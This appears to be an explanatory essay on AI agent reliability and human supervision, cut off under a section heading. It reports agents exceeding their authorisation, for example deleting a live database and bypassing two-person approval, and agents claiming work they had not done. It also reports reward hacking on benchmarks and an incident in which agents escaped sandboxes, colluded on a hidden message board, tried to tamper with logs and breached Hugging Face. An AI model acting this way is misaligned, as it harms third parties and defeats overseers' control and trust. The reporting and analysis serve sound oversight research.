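An agent that makes errors a tenth as often can take ten times as many steps with the same chance of success. This helps explain why an agent can answer almost any single question about a project and still fail to complete it. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) observed that agents often seemed to struggle more with stringing actions together than with the knowledge or skill needed for single steps.

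An agent that can repair its mistakes is more likely to complete a long task. If it makes a mistake in 1% of steps but notices and fixes nine out of ten, only 0.1% of steps leave an error behind. Its chance of completing 100 steps is then 90%, compared with 37% without repairs. Infobae's *Inteligencia artificial* (2025) lists adapting to errors among the reasons agents had learned to complete longer tasks, along with better reasoning and use of tools.

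An agent can fix a mistake only if it can detect the mistake and undo it. A programming agent can run tests after each change, read any error messages and try again. An agent that emails a customer's details to the wrong address may get no error message, and it can't take the email back.

One mistake can also lead to others. If an agent misreads the request at step 2, it may carry out the next 98 steps perfectly and still deliver the wrong thing. If it saves the misunderstanding in its notes, it will reread that misunderstanding every time it consults them.

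### The 50% time horizon

The non-profit METR measures agents by the length of the tasks they can complete, based on the time a human expert needs rather than the time the agent takes. An agent's 50% time horizon is the task length at which METR predicts it will succeed half the time.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to do most of the tasks, and uses the geometric mean of their successful times as the task's length. If two people take one hour and four hours, the length is two hours. For some tasks, METR relies on experts' estimates instead. An agent attempts each task six times, and METR fits a logistic curve, the same S-shaped curve as in the loan model, to predict success from task length.

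GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, had a 50% horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes. According to tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, a series of posts on the forum LessWrong, its 80% horizon was 25 minutes. Those two points determine a logistic curve, with t as the task length in minutes:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−0.565 × log₂(137 / t)))

This curve gives GPT-5 an 89% chance on a ten-minute task and a 26% chance on an eight-hour one.

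Much of GPT-5's failure seems to come from particular tasks that it can't do, even with repeated attempts, rather than from random slips. If it had the same risk of failure in every minute's worth of work, its 80% horizon would be about 44 minutes, not 25. METR also reports that on tasks of about 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on roughly a third and always failed on another third. If each attempt were a coin toss, six attempts would all succeed on only one task in 64.

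### From one hour to about sixteen

The 50% horizon rose quickly between early 2025 and spring 2026:

| Model | When METR reported it | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | March 2025 | 59 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | 1 hour 32 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | May 2026 | Roughly 16 hours |

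METR switched to a larger set of tasks in early 2026, so the last two values aren't strictly comparable with the others. This switch probably explains why Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, gives about three hours for GPT-5. The switch accounts for only a small part of the rise.

The recent estimates are also very uncertain. Lee notes that METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours. The model had solved some of METR's hardest tasks, so METR had few failures from which to estimate its limit. *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it*, from Faster, Please!, gives roughly 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview and repeats METR's warning about noise. In May, METR added a notice to its chart that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its existing tasks.

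METR published its next major update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Some abilities were still growing exponentially, but the models were weaker at tasks that needed judgement than at programming.

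#### Higher reliability

A success rate of 50% is too low for most work that nobody checks, so METR also publishes 80% horizons, which are much shorter. GPT-5 raised the record 80% horizon from 20 minutes to 25. Claude Mythos Preview's was a few hours, and Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* puts it at four. METR doesn't report a 99% horizon, because that would need many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty ones could distort the result.

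#### Cheating and other sources of error

Reward hacking can make an agent's horizon look longer than it is. METR searches the runs for cheating, and human reviewers decide whether to change the score. Suppose an agent honestly solves half of all two-hour tasks and passes another 10% by tricking the scorer. If cheating improves its odds of passing equally at every task length and the curve is as steep as GPT-5's, counting those passes as successes raises its horizon from 2 hours to about 3.3. As agents get better at cheating, the measured horizon depends more on how many cheats the reviewers find and how they score them.

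The human times add further uncertainty. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) repeated the analysis with different assumptions about these times. Taking people's failed attempts into account raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, and a large systematic error in the human times could move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The horizons' doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. The growth rate is therefore better established than the horizon of any single model, although ErnestScribbler couldn't test whether METR had given the harder tasks to more skilled people.

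METR's first paper estimated that time horizons had doubled every seven months since 2019, and faster in 2024. Newsroom America reports a doubling time of four months for the plot before the November update. But each doubling doesn't necessarily represent the same amount of progress. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes were almost equally difficult for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

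### Difficulty, not working hours

A 16-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people 16 hours, not to how long an agent can work alone. METR says that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so an agent might need only half an hour for a two-hour task. An agent can also run for days on easy work. For example, METR counts a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because different people or agents could solve them separately.

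The human times also come from people who are new to the project. An employee who knows the code may finish up to ten times faster, according to an estimate Naam cites. METR's tasks are tidier than most jobs, with complete instructions and automatic scoring. METR later found that agents did substantially worse when it judged their work as a whole rather than by an automatic test.

Results from real work are lower. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports how often the company's agents completed its researchers' tasks without help. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the estimated success rate rose from 23% in March 2026 to 46% in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%. Success also varied with the type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing code for the systems that run models.

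Naam uses these figures and similar ones from Google to estimate 80% horizons of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. His OpenAI estimate is more generous than the company's own because he allows for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools. He concludes that METR's chart and the forecasts based on it are wrong about the real world. The forecasts may well be wrong if they treat a benchmark hour as an hour of company work. METR warns against reading its chart that way, and part of the gap between its figures and the companies' exists because a company's own researchers work faster than newcomers. Still, a manager deciding what to delegate will learn more from the company figures.

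In the November update, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of them useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Neither task has an answer that a program can check, so it is also hard to train models to do them better through reinforcement learning.

### Doing more than the user asked

Time horizons measure failures in which an agent can't do the work, but an agent can also exceed a task's scope while completing it. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that was given the inbox request and correctly listed what to archive or delete, but had already archived several threads and deleted a few promotional e-mails. The user lost nothing important, but the agent had made a decision she had reserved for herself.

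To measure how often this happens, the team collected 44 real cases and developed them into 286 tasks in areas such as office work, finance and healthcare. Each task has an instruction, a definition of success and a list of actions that the user has not authorised. The test environment doesn't block these actions, but the agent can always finish the task without them. In one task, the user wants help with a program error and lets the agent consult an online forum. The agent finds the right fix, but also posts sensitive code on the forum from the user's account.

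The team ran every task in three harnesses and at two levels of reasoning effort, using four models: Claude Sonnet 5, GLM 5.3, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash. The agents took at least one unauthorised action in 19.2% of 6,864 runs, which SmarterArticles reports as "one in five".

| Runs compared | Share with an unauthorised action |
|---|---|
| Best combination (GPT-5.6 Sol, high effort) | 10.5% |
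| Worst combination (GLM 5.3, high effort) | 26.6% |
| Low and high reasoning effort | 19.3% and 19.1% |
| Ordinary pressure and planted malicious instructions | 23.5% and 17.6% |
| Agent consulted the user before finishing, or did not | 14.0% and 21.6% |

More capable agents don't automatically stay within their instructions. Three of the models completed about 95% of the tasks, but 19.1% of all completed runs included an unauthorised action. A user who checks only whether the job is done would miss these actions. The rate also varied by harness, with GPT-5.6 Sol overstepping in about 14% of runs in two harnesses and 19% in the third.

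This result is encouraging but doesn't prove that asking prevents overstepping. Agents that ask may be more careful in other ways, and the simulated user always refused unauthorised proposals, which a busy person might not do. Asking also reduces the autonomy that makes an agent useful.

The team built the tasks around situations that had already led agents to overstep, so the 19.2% is not the rate for everyday use. It could also be too low for those situations, since only the listed actions counted. In one run, Gemini 3.8 Flash had to find a sales target in its own workspace and ended up reading a private finance file elsewhere on the computer. Each run had a five-minute limit, so the benchmark provides little evidence about tasks that last hours.

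### What users report

In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) studied agent failures in ordinary use. They used a language model to search 163,487 Reddit posts from January 2025 to June 2026 and found 6,623 reports of agents handling a task in a way the user didn't want. They excluded cases where an agent wasn't able to do the work.

The most common complaint, at 15.4% of the reports, was that an agent kept running without making progress. Another 13.0% were about agents that ignored an explicit instruction, 11.5% about agents that departed from the agreed plan, and 10.3% about agents that claimed to have done something they hadn't. One user found that an agent had left one of 15 files unchanged after reporting that it had updated them all. Agents that went beyond the task accounted for 7.5% of the reports, and agents that took a serious step without asking accounted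 for 4.2%. Only 1.2% were about agents that asked too often.

These percentages measure complaints, not how often agents fail. The team also described the failures to 73 experienced users, and found no correlation between how many of them had experienced a failure and how often it appeared on Reddit. Agents that kept running without progress were common in both sources. But 13 of 16 users had used an agent that flattered them or apologised too much, while this behaviour accounted for only 1.3% of the Reddit reports. The users thought the most serious failures were the hardest to notice, so both sources may undercount them.

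Over the 18 months, failures to follow instructions or plans fell from 31% of the reports to 21%, while complaints about wasted time and money, or about agents stopping too early, became more common. Mittal and colleagues suggest that agents got better at following instructions, so people gave them larger tasks with more room for waste.

### Too much access

Some failures are serious mainly because of the permissions people gave the agent. Yue wanted only suggestions, so her agent needed permission to read her e-mail but not to delete it. With read-only access, it could not have deleted anything even if it had forgotten her rule. She could have granted permission to delete after approving its suggestions.

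*When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes two cases from 2025 in which AI agents did damage. A coding agent from the company Replit deleted a company founder's live database during a freeze, when nobody was supposed to change anything, and the founder found out afterwards. Amazon's agent Kiro was supposed to fix a bug, but it had an engineer's elevated access and made a change that should have needed two people's approval. The change took an AWS service in mainland China offline for about 13 hours, affecting customers who had never used the agent.

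Both agents exceeded their scope, but narrower permissions could have limited the damage. If the founder's database had been read-only during the freeze, the agent's command would have failed with an error instead of emptying the database.

Wang and colleagues analysed 695 incidents and found the same 12 types of failure at low and high autonomy. What people could see, stop or undo depended on how the agent was set up as well as on the model. The incidents come from public databases, which mostly record cases that caused harm or controversy, so they can't show how often a given set-up fails.

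### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, a cybersecurity benchmark. The agents were allowed to work on the benchmark's problems in sandboxes, isolated computer environments meant to keep them off the internet. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that they escaped and compromised parts of the company's own research systems and those of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. An unreleased research model about as large as GPT-5.6 Sol was mainly responsible, and the agents were running with reduced safeguards.

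OpenAI invited two METR employees and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, to investigate. Greenblatt's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes used an unauthorised message board. Within four hours they had developed a way to cheat on the whole benchmark. They then spent days trying to get the scorer to accept their cheats, and tried to tamper with logs. noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident* reports that the agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and that about 700 agents took part in the attack.

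Accounts of the motive differ. In late July, Fortune (2026) reported that the agents were looking for the benchmark's answers in Hugging Face's datasets. According to noze, METR concluded that they were mainly trying to find out how the scorer worked. METR's version is probably more reliable because its investigators studied the agents' messages and reasoning, but 7% of the transcripts they examined were fake. In both accounts, the agents were trying to get a high score on the test.

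Hugging Face noticed the attack before OpenAI knew that its own agents were responsible. The attack took place from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. According to its technical report, OpenAI discovered its agents' likely role on 20 July. It published its first account the next day. Willison (2026) adds in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that when OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke the credentials involved, Hugging Face had already done so.

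CyberScoop's *OpenAI* reports that the behaviour behind the attack had already emerged in OpenAI's research environment in May. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) says that the company missed or failed to act on several signs of agents breaking out of their test environments, and that the agents had also reached other outside organisations' systems. These facts come from OpenAI's own report of 26 August. The outside investigators can't confirm the earlier history because OpenAI asked them to examine only 7 to 13 July, as Fortune (2026) points out. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) says that they had six days at OpenAI's offices and that, apart from the removals noted in the report, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions.

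The agents were capable, but they went far beyond their task, and their sandboxes failed to contain them. CyberScoop reports that OpenAI considers the incident as much a failure of alignment (how well a model's behaviour matches what people intend) as of security. OpenAI also argues in its technical report that the automatic safeguards in its public products would have detected the attack as unsafe. The company planned tighter network isolation for its research systems, closer monitoring of its models' reasoning and a central team process for responding to incidents. By November, OpenAI reported that its researchers' documented work on safety and alignment had grown by 77% between January and September, with much of the increase after the attack.

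## How well people supervise autonomous systems

According to the ICRC, people supervising a system need awareness of the situation, time to step in and a working means of doing so. Supervision can fail when just one of these is missing. OpenAI could have shut down the agents that attacked Hugging Face, but it didn't learn of their role until a week after the attack. Summer Yue saw her agent deleting e-mails but couldn't stop it from her phone. In "friendly fire" accidents that the ICRC cites, air defence systems shot down aircraft before an operator had time to switch the systems off.

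Meeting all three conditions isn't always enough. The ICRC warns that supervisors may trust a machine too much, or treat it as an authority and feel less responsible for what it does. Taking over can also be dangerous. An aircraft can't stop in mid-air, and a switch from autopilot to manual control can be catastrophic if the pilot doesn't know what the aircraft is doing. To know when to step in, a supervisor also has to predict what the system will do next, which is difficult in unpredictable surroundings.

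### The arithmetic of checking

Suppose a bank's systems make 10,000 decisions a day and a person needs two minutes to check each one. Checking them all would take about 333 hours, or 42 reviewers each working an eight-hour day. One reviewer could check 240 decisions a day, or 2.4% of the total.

The number of mistakes a reviewer finds depends on which 240 of the day's decisions she checks. If 50 of the day's decisions are wrong and she checks a random sample, she'll see about one of them on average, and on 30% of days she'll see none. A good referral rule might send her 240 doubtful cases that include 30 of the wrong decisions. The other 20 mistakes would still go through without review.

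With 42 reviewers, someone would look at every mistake, but each reviewer would see only about one wrong decision a day among more than 200 correct ones. A reviewer who approved everything without reading it would still be right 99.5% of the time, so her manager couldn't tell from her accuracy that she had stopped checking. If the bank allowed only 20 seconds per decision, it would need only seven reviewers. But that may not be enough time to look up the customer's past payments, which would leave the reviewer with little information besides the model's recommendation.

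### The cases that automation leaves to people

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that automating most of a job can make the rest of it harder. She wrote mainly about industrial plants, where designers automated the tasks they could and left the others to operators, who also had to watch the automatic system and take over when it failed. Operators therefore faced the rarest and hardest situations with less practice, because the machine now did the routine work that had maintained their skills.

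A clerk who judges 480 card payments a day learns what ordinary payments look like. Once the bank automates the clear cases, she sees only the doubtful ones, and a clerk hired a year later may never learn what ordinary payments look like. Watching the system is a poor substitute for doing the work. Bainbridge pointed out that people can't watch a display attentively for more than about half an hour when little happens on it. She concluded that the most reliable systems may need the most operator training, because their operators get the least practice.

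Bainbridge explained why skills might fade, but not how much or how quickly. Studies of colonoscopy have since tried to measure this.

### Loss of skill in colonoscopy

During a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to check the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI software can mark suspicious spots on the screen. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a randomised trial of 685 patients in which doctors found adenomas in 54.8% of patients with the software and 40.4% without it.

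A 2025 Polish study measured how often doctors found adenomas during colonoscopies without AI, before and after they began using it routinely. The rate fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. But the study compared two periods instead of randomly assigned groups, so a change in patients or workload could explain part of the drop. *Augmentation or erosion?* treats the result as a reason for more research, not as proof that AI erodes skill.

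Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, looked for the same effect in Norway and didn't find it. Thirteen doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies in three phases, and the team recorded how often the doctors found at least one polyp (a growth on the bowel wall) of 5 millimetres or more.

| | Before using AI | While using AI | After AI was removed |
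|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The software helped only the less experienced doctors. After allowing for differences between doctors, Pedersen and colleagues found no significant lasting gain or loss in either group. The less experienced doctors' final rate of 36.3% is weak evidence of a lasting improvement, because three of the seven did 25 colonoscopies or fewer in the final phase and those who did the most already had high rates.

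However, the trial can't rule out a loss of skill. For the experienced doctors, the 95% interval runs from a drop of about five percentage points to a rise of about two. They had also used the software for an average of only about 180 colonoscopies each, and years of use could have a different effect.

### Automation bias

Even reviewers who have lost no skill can show automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when they should question it. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* describes an experiment in which nine readers looked for aneurysms (bulges in the arteries) in 20 brain scans, once with AI and once without. In some scans, the software had wrongly marked a harmless feature.

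The least experienced readers rated these scans as unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without AI, but in only 7 of 30 with the false marks. The number fell from 18 to 14 for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 19 for very experienced ones. The experiment was small, and the counts imply that half the scans had a false mark, which is probably far more than a hospital would see.

*Augmentation or erosion?* also reports a mammography experiment in which readers' accuracy fell sharply when the AI's suggestions were wrong. In another trial, incorrect advice from a model misled even physicians trained to use AI. Long experience seems to have protected readers better in the aneurysm study, but today's very experienced readers presumably learned much of their work without AI. If Bainbridge was right, people who have always worked with AI may be less protected.

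### When people and AI decide together

A bank that has a person review a model's output usually expects the two together to do better than either alone. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) tested this expectation by pooling 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. In over 95% of the human-AI combinations, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output.

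On average, people working with an AI system performed 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse (95% interval 0.07 to 0.39) than either the people or the AI system alone, whichever was better. The second difference is small by the usual convention. Results varied widely between experiments.

Combinations helped when people were better than the AI to begin with. They then beat people alone by 0.46 standard deviations, whereas they fell 0.54 short of the AI when the AI was better. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with two tasks from one study, in which the AI was equally accurate at both:

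| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying birds in photographs | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

People who are good at a task may also know better when to overrule the machine. People who are less good at it can make the result worse. Suppose a model is wrong on 50 of 1,000 payments, and a reviewer working alone would be wrong on 100. She follows the model on 800 payments and her own judgement on the other 200, but chooses those 200 no better than at random. On average, there will be 40 mistakes in the first group and 20 in the second, for a total of 60, which is ten more than the model would have made alone.

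The type of task also mattered. Combinations of people and AI lost 0.27 standard deviations when people had to choose between fixed options and gained 0.19 when they had to create something, such as text or an image. The gain is based on only 34 results and could be due to chance, although the difference between the two kinds of task was statistically significant. Vaccaro and colleagues think creative work benefits because AI can fill in routine parts while a person supplies the ideas. In most of the decision experiments, the person and the AI each made the whole decision. Only three experiments assigned them separate parts in advance, too few to show whether this works better.

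Showing people the AI's confidence or an explanation of its answer made no significant difference on average. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) suspect participants had too little chance to learn. They reanalysed the 74 papers behind the 106 experiments and found that a typical study gave people about 30 cases in one session, without letting them practise first or showing them the correct answers afterwards. Only ten of the papers included such feedback.

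With both explanations and feedback, human-AI combinations outperformed the better of the two working alone by 0.30 standard deviations, although the interval included zero. With explanations but no feedback, they did worse than the better of the two by 0.31. Berger and colleagues caution that no experiment directly compared feedback with no feedback, so other differences between the studies may explain the gap. Still, it makes sense that an explanation helps more when people can find out whether the answer it supported was right.

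AI has become better than people at more tasks since these experiments, so the unfavourable case has probably become more common. In one trial covered in *Augmentation or erosion?*, physicians working on written medical cases scored 76% with GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, and 74% without it, even though GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

### How users supervise a coding agent

In such experiments, researchers decide when a person sees the machine's output, whereas users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, can largely decide this themselves. By default, they approve each action before the agent takes it, but they can switch to automatic approval and interrupt when something goes wrong. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) draws on millions of interactions from late 2025 and early 2026 with Claude Code and with agents that other companies built on Anthropic's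 models.

Most of the agent's turns, the stretches of work between starting and stopping, were short, with a median of about 45 seconds. Anthropic focused mainly on the 99.9th percentile, the length that only one turn in 1,000 exceeds. This length rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026, then declined somewhat. The rise was gradual, with no jumps when new models came out, so users' growing trust, more ambitious tasks and product improvements probably contributed to it along with better models.

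People with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in about 20% of them, while those with around 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. Anthropic interprets these patterns as a change in how people supervise. Users who approve every step rarely need to interrupt because they can refuse the next one, but users who let the agent run have to watch for problems and step in.

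This is plausible, but the number of interruptions doesn't show whether users caught the mistakes that mattered. About 32% of interruptions supplied missing technical context or a correction, and 17% occurred because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. The most experienced users are also unusual. The approval figures cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions by the time the study came out in February must have averaged about five a day. People who trusted the agent less may have stopped using it.

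The agent also stopped to ask questions, and on complex tasks it did this more often than people interrupted it. It asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. It stopped to offer the user a choice between approaches in 35% of cases, to clarify a vague request in 13% and to ask for approval in 11%. Such questions save the user from watching constantly, but an agent that misunderstands a request and is confident in its interpretation is unlikely to ask.

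Anthropic examined nearly a million actions by other companies' agents. A person seemed to be involved in some way in 73% of them, and only 0.8% seemed irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. Human involvement was lower on complex tasks (67%) than on the simplest ones (87%), partly because approving each step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows.

Claude produced these classifications, and privacy rules prevented the researchers from reading the underlying data. They checked its judgements on internal data and found that it sometimes labelled actions as having human involvement when they had none, so the true shares may be lower. The study also covers only one company's models. Nearly half the actions were in software engineering, where people can test a result before they release it. A lawyer or doctor may need almost as much effort to check an agent's work as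 to do the work themselves.

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examined who made the decisions in about 400,000 Claude Code sessions. People made about 70% of the decisions about what to do but only 20% of those about how to do it, leaving the rest to the agent.

Users who knew the subject well were better at recovering when the agent ran into problems. Among sessions with clear signs of failure, such as errors or failed tests, 15% of those with experts still ended in verified success, compared with 4% for novices. Experts here are people who know the task, such as the accounting rules a program must follow, and they need not work as programmers. A model rated both expertise and success from the same transcripts, partly by noting whether the user corrected Claude or Claude corrected the user. It may therefore have rated some users as novices because their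 sessions went badly.

### Rules written in advance

A user could also decide beforehand what an agent may do, instead of approving actions or watching it work. Yan (2026) compared this approach with two others in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* The 113 participants, none of whom worked in software, supervised an agent through a simulated day of e-mail, travel and shopping. The agent attempted 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass.

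One group approved or refused every action. In the second group, a model allowed some actions and referred the rest to the participant. The third group wrote four rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information.

| | Approving every action | A model reviewing first | The user's own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
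| Unrequested actions blocked | 60% | 54% | 40% |
| Approval requests per person | 18 | 10 | 10.9 |
| Total time spent, including writing rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

The third group's rules blocked the fewest unrequested actions, although the difference from the second group was no longer statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Participants set 114 of their 140 rules to "ask", so they still had to decide when the agent requested approval. When asked, they approved 67% of the unrequested actions, compared with 40% in the group that was asked to approve every action. Yan can't say why, and the comparison is imperfect because the third group wasn't asked about every action.

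Stricter rules would sometimes not have interfered with the requested tasks. None of those tasks involved reading private information, so answering "never" for that category would have blocked only unrequested actions. But participants didn't know this when they wrote the rules, and only 10 of 35 chose "never".

The second group's results show the risk of relying on good referrals alone. The model referred all seven unrequested actions and only three others, so participants should have refused most of the requests. They still approved 46% of the unrequested actions.

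Some of these approvals may have been reasonable. In the group that approved everything, 88% allowed the agent to call the airport to confirm a flight, which many people would consider helpful. The participants also had no real money or data at stake. Even so, all three groups reported feeling in control, so feeling in control is poor evidence that a user is limiting the agent.

Anthropic advises governments not to require approval of every action, because this would slow people down without necessarily improving safety. In Yan's experiment, approving every action gave the best protection, but participants made only 18 decisions, at about eight seconds each. A working agent may take hundreds of actions a day, and neither study shows how well people would keep checking that many actions.

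### What makes supervision effective

A reviewer's time is probably best spent on decisions that nobody can undo. If 0.8% of the bank's 10,000 daily decisions were irreversible, as in Anthropic's sample, one person could check all 80 in under three hours and spend the rest of the day on doubtful cases and a small random sample. But the bank's true share may be quite different, and someone would first have to identify the irreversible ones correctly.

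The bank can delay the remaining actions. Yan suggests a short countdown before a reversible action so that the user can cancel it, and a way to undo it afterwards. The bank could similarly hold a large transfer for an hour while it contacts the customer. This helps only if someone notices the problem within the hour, and a delay doesn't work for a driverless car that has to brake at once.

A reviewer also needs information that doesn't come from the system she is checking. For example, she can check the customer's account rather than rely on an agent's report that it has paid a refund. She can also record her own judgement before she sees the model's. Suppose she does this for the earlier 1,000 payments, where the model is wrong on 50 and she is wrong on 100. If their mistakes are independent, they disagree on about 140 payments and make the same mistake on only five. If a colleague then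 settled every disagreement correctly, those five mistakes would remain.

Judging all 1,000 payments herself takes the reviewer a lot of work, so the bank might reserve this method for large payments. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a similar approach for doctors, who would form their own ideas before consulting the AI and then investigate any disagreement. Nobody has yet shown that this approach improves patients' health.

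Reviewers also need the authority to refuse. If the bank expects 240 checks a day and requires a written reason for every refusal but none for an approval, a tired reviewer will tend to approve. Removing that pressure helps but isn't enough. Yan's participants could refuse without penalty, and they still let through many actions they hadn't asked for.

The bank can mix known frauds into its reviewers' work to test whether they are checking. A reviewer who catches 12 of 20 misses 40% of them, even if 99.5% of her ordinary decisions are right. If the bank tells her each time which ones she missed, she also gets the feedback that most of the experiments on people and AI left out.

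## Whether human control is still essential

A bank whose staff no longer approve individual payments can still control its fraud model. Its managers decide how bad a wrongly blocked payment is compared with a missed fraud, what the model may do, and when to switch it off.

| Kind of control | Example at the bank | When a person acts |
|---|---|---|
| Approving actions | A clerk confirms each block | For every payment |
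| Setting goals | Managers decide what each type of mistake costs | When the bank's aims change |
| Setting limits | The model can block payments but can't close accounts | When the bank gives it a new task or permission |
| Correcting and stopping | Engineers retrain the model or switch it off | When something goes wrong |

Many disputes about human control arise because people are thinking of different rows of this table, so both sides can be right about the same fraud model. Those who consider human control outdated usually mean that people shouldn't have to approve every action, while those who consider it essential often mean that people must be able to limit, correct and stop the system.

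Defenders of human control argue that it improves results, protects against failures in unfamiliar situations, leaves someone responsible for mistakes, and preserves the ability to correct AI at all. Better technology could invalidate some of these arguments without affecting the others. For example, even if a model made fewer mistakes than any clerk, there could still be nobody responsible when it wrongly denied a customer a mortgage.

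### Better results

The argument from results depends on people noticing some of a model's mistakes and correcting more mistakes than they introduce. The second condition often fails. In the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues pooled, people and AI together did worse on average than the better of the two alone. Review also takes time, and there is none when a driverless car is about to hit a cyclist.

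The UN General Assembly set up a panel of 40 scientists and other experts in 2025 to assess the evidence on AI. The panel's *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) states that a human reviewer at the end of a workflow, or even at every step, doesn't automatically improve the outcome. The panel would rather assign people to tasks that involve high uncertainty, ethical judgement or a lot of context, and to tasks whose results a program can't yet check.

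Defenders of human control can reply that someone has to decide what a good result is. In the earlier example, a bank without reviewers blocked payments once the chance of fraud reached about 17%, because it set the cost of wrongly blocking a customer at 20 euros and the cost of missing a fraud at 100. If it set the first cost at 50 euros, the threshold would rise to 33%. The bank would therefore block a payment with a 25% chance of fraud under the first valuation but approve it under the second, and no test of the model's accuracy can show which valuation is right.

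A system could try to learn how people value different outcomes from their behaviour, for instance from how many customers leave after a wrongly blocked payment. But customers, fraud victims and shareholders may want different thresholds for blocking payments, so someone still has to decide whose wishes count. As models improve, the argument that human control improves results therefore gives less support to having people approve each action, but remains a good reason for people to set the goals.

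People can also improve results without checking the machine's answers. The UN panel reports that AI has helped screen over 600,000 people in India for diabetic eye disease. It attributes the benefit partly to an existing care network that made sure patients got follow-up treatment.

### Unfamiliar situations

*The stochastic nature of machine learning and its implications for high-consequence AI* (Stadelmann, Merkt and Barr, 2026) describes a riddle that a language model got wrong. A surgeon who is a boy's father says he can't operate on the boy because the boy is his son. Asked who the surgeon is to the boy, the model answered that the surgeon was the boy's mother, although the riddle says he is the father. The web has many copies of a similar riddle in which "his mother" is correct, and the model followed that version instead of the wording it was given.

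Newer models may well get this riddle right. Stadelmann and colleagues argue more broadly that a learned model can match people on average and still make mistakes that hardly any person would make. Methods for estimating a model's uncertainty help, but they can't rule out confident errors. The three researchers therefore want people to stay actively involved in irreversible decisions, especially in military use.

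Human control works only if a person recognises in time that the machine has misread a situation. Anyone who reads the riddle carefully can see the mistake, but a supervisor who has watched a reliable system for months may not be paying close attention and, if Bainbridge is right, will probably also be out of practice. Even an alert person can be wrong, like the remote assistant whose incorrect information led a Waymo past a stopped school bus.

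Limits on what a model can approve can protect people even if nobody notices a problem. Suppose thieves have 200 stolen cards and have learned to make payments that the bank's model rates as genuine. If the bank lets the model approve at most 300 euros per card per day, the thieves can take no more than 60,000 euros a day through automatic approvals, whatever probabilities the model gives. The limit also inconveniences honest customers, who have to confirm large purchases such as a sofa. Managers have to decide whether the protection is worth that inconvenience, but they can do so once, in advance.

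### Someone to answer for mistakes

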